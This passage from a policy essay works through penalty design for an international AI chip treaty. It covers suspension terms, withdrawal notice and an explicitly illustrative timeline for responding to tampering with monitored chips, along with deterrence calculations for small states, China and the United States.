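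Fixed terms for relief reduce the danger of lock-in, since the target knows what it has to do and no rival can keep changing the conditions. They also make it harder for a frightened government to lift a penalty early. The treaty could add that time the target spends carrying out reprisals doesn't count toward the suspension, so that retaliation would lengthen the penalty. Somebody would have to decide whether a drop in mineral exports was a reprisal or an ordinary licensing delay, and that dispute could be as bitter as the first one. Fixed terms do weaken deterrence somewhat, because a state can work out the penalty for a violation beforehand and may decide to accept it.

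The Iran deal's expiry date pushed three governments to act within weeks of a war. Finke identifies other problems with a fixed end date for limits on AI. Developers who expected no renewal would use the time before expiry to prepare a burst of development, and interested parties would know exactly when to lobby. He still recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out safer conditions for relaxing the limits. A penalty clause could avoid an abrupt end if open cases and suspensions continued after the other limits expired. A state would then gain nothing by stalling, though it might object to a penalty that outlasted the agreement it had signed.

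A state could also try to escape a penalty by withdrawing from the treaty. Finke recommends a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members might have to respond to an outsider that was catching up. That is shorter than the notice periods in the other drafts and at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites, but a penalty procedure of two months would still finish before the state could leave. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left would also lose its large clusters and its right to buy chips, which is much worse than a suspension. But Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and a state that would lose too much by leaving may cheat instead.

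### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule combines these choices. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government or research group has proposed it. The trigger is eight unexplained alarms at one site within a year. Members would need trial data to set this number sensibly.

| Day | Event | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The eighth alarm | The monitoring system notifies all members, and the operator must switch off the suspect chips |
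| 5 | Deadline for the host state's explanation | The inspection goes ahead |
| 7 | Deadline for access | The inspectors record a refusal |
| 30 | Deadline for the inspectors' report | The chips stay off and a second team takes over |
| 37 | 30 days after a refusal | New chip deliveries stop |
| 60 | 30 days after a report that confirms tampering | New chip deliveries stop |
| 150 | 90 days into a suspension for tampering | Deliveries resume if inspectors have full access and can account for every chip |

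Ten of the 14 other council members can stop the suspension during the 30 days before it starts. Deliveries in those 30 days may not exceed the previous year's monthly average, to keep the accused from stocking up. Everyone can also use that average as the baseline for checking that deliveries have stopped.

A state that admits the inspectors before day 37 escapes the suspension for refusal. It might use the delay to clean up the site, so the treaty would treat missing or destroyed chips as tampered ones. The MIRI draft helps here because it bars owners from destroying AI chips without oversight and counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. A state that admits inspectors only after the suspension has begun must wait out the same 90 days as a confirmed violator, because otherwise every guilty state would refuse first.

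If inspectors confirm tampering a second time within three years, the suspension lasts at least 180 days and also covers chipmaking equipment. Any harsher penalty is not automatic and needs an ordinary vote. To keep rivals from prolonging a suspension, deliveries also resume at the end of the minimum term if the state has offered access and the inspectors do not come within ten days.

In the earlier case of the 400 broken seals, the host state blamed a maintenance contractor. Under this schedule, the inspectors would only have to confirm that somebody had opened the chips by hand. The host state is responsible for tampering at a declared site unless it reports the damage within five days and lets the inspectors in. It did neither, so deliveries stop on day 60 and resume on day 150 at the earliest. At 10,000 chips a month, it loses 45,000 chip-months, as well as the use of the 400 chips. If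 it had reported the damage in time and let the inspectors in, it would have lost only the 400 chips.

If the contractor story is true, an innocent government suffers a three-month suspension for failing to notice what happened in its own data centre. A guilty government, however, could open four chips, study them and then report a burglary. The treaty could limit each state to two such exemptions in three years, but a guilty state's engineers might learn what they need from two sets of chips.

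### A small state, China and the United States

The schedule may not deter a small state that imports all its chips, even though such a state has few ways to retaliate and no chip factories of its own. If it receives 500 chips a month, it loses only 2,250 chip-months in a 90-day suspension. It gains 2,400 chip-months by using 400 tampered chips for six months, and its chance of being penalised is only 40 per cent. By the formula above, the suspension would have to last about five months to deter it. A state that bought all its chips before it signed and plans to buy no more would lose nothing, however long the suspension lasted. The minimum term should therefore depend on the number of tampered chips relative to the state's normal deliveries, and the parties would need some other penalty for states that have stopped buying.

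Small states also have the most to fear from a false finding, since they may lack the allies to collect ten votes. If a foreign company owns the data centre, the penalty falls on a host state that gained little from the tampering, though the owner's government might have benefited.

China already makes some AI chips of its own, and American export controls limit what it can import. If it received only 1,000 foreign chips a month, deterring the use of 20,000 tampered chips for six months would take a suspension of about two years. If it received none, no suspension would work. Washington would have to allow deliveries before it could withhold them, but Congress is close to banning sales of the best chips. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that talks between the two governments should remain a modest exchange of technical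 practices and exclude export controls. If the talks are limited in this way, nobody will be negotiating the terms of chip deliveries.

A chip-producing state could instead face a cut in what it may produce. The MIRI draft allows the Executive Council to limit the total number of AI chips made each year, and a treaty could give each producer an allowance and reduce it after confirmed tampering. The violator would have to make the cut itself, with inspectors watching its factories. The other parties could also raise their own limits by a fixed amount, much as a WTO member withdraws concessions. They would not need the violator's cooperation, but everyone would then be building more AI, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

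China might also refuse to join on these terms. MIRI gave both powers a veto because it considered their participation essential. Under the schedule, China would have no vote in its own case and would need ten other governments to side with it. The United States would be in the same position, and American senators would probably dislike it just as much.

If the United States were the violator, the schedule would almost certainly fail at day 60, because the firms required to stop deliveries would be reluctant to defy Washington. Washington could also retaliate by cutting off chips to the countries that had let the penalty stand.

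A deposit would be harder to evade. The MIRI draft mentions the option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. In a milder version, each great power would keep some of its governed chips in a third country, use them remotely and lose access for a fixed time after confirmed tampering. The full loss would begin on the first day, whoever made the chips. To deter the use of 20,000 tampered chips for six months, again with a 40 per cent chance of a penalty, a three-month loss of access would have to cover at least 100,000 chips, which would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each.

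Neither power would want to run military or secret work on chips in another country, so the deposit would hold only each power's less sensitive computing. The host country's operator would also have to cut off a violator's access, and the violator would direct its threats at the host.
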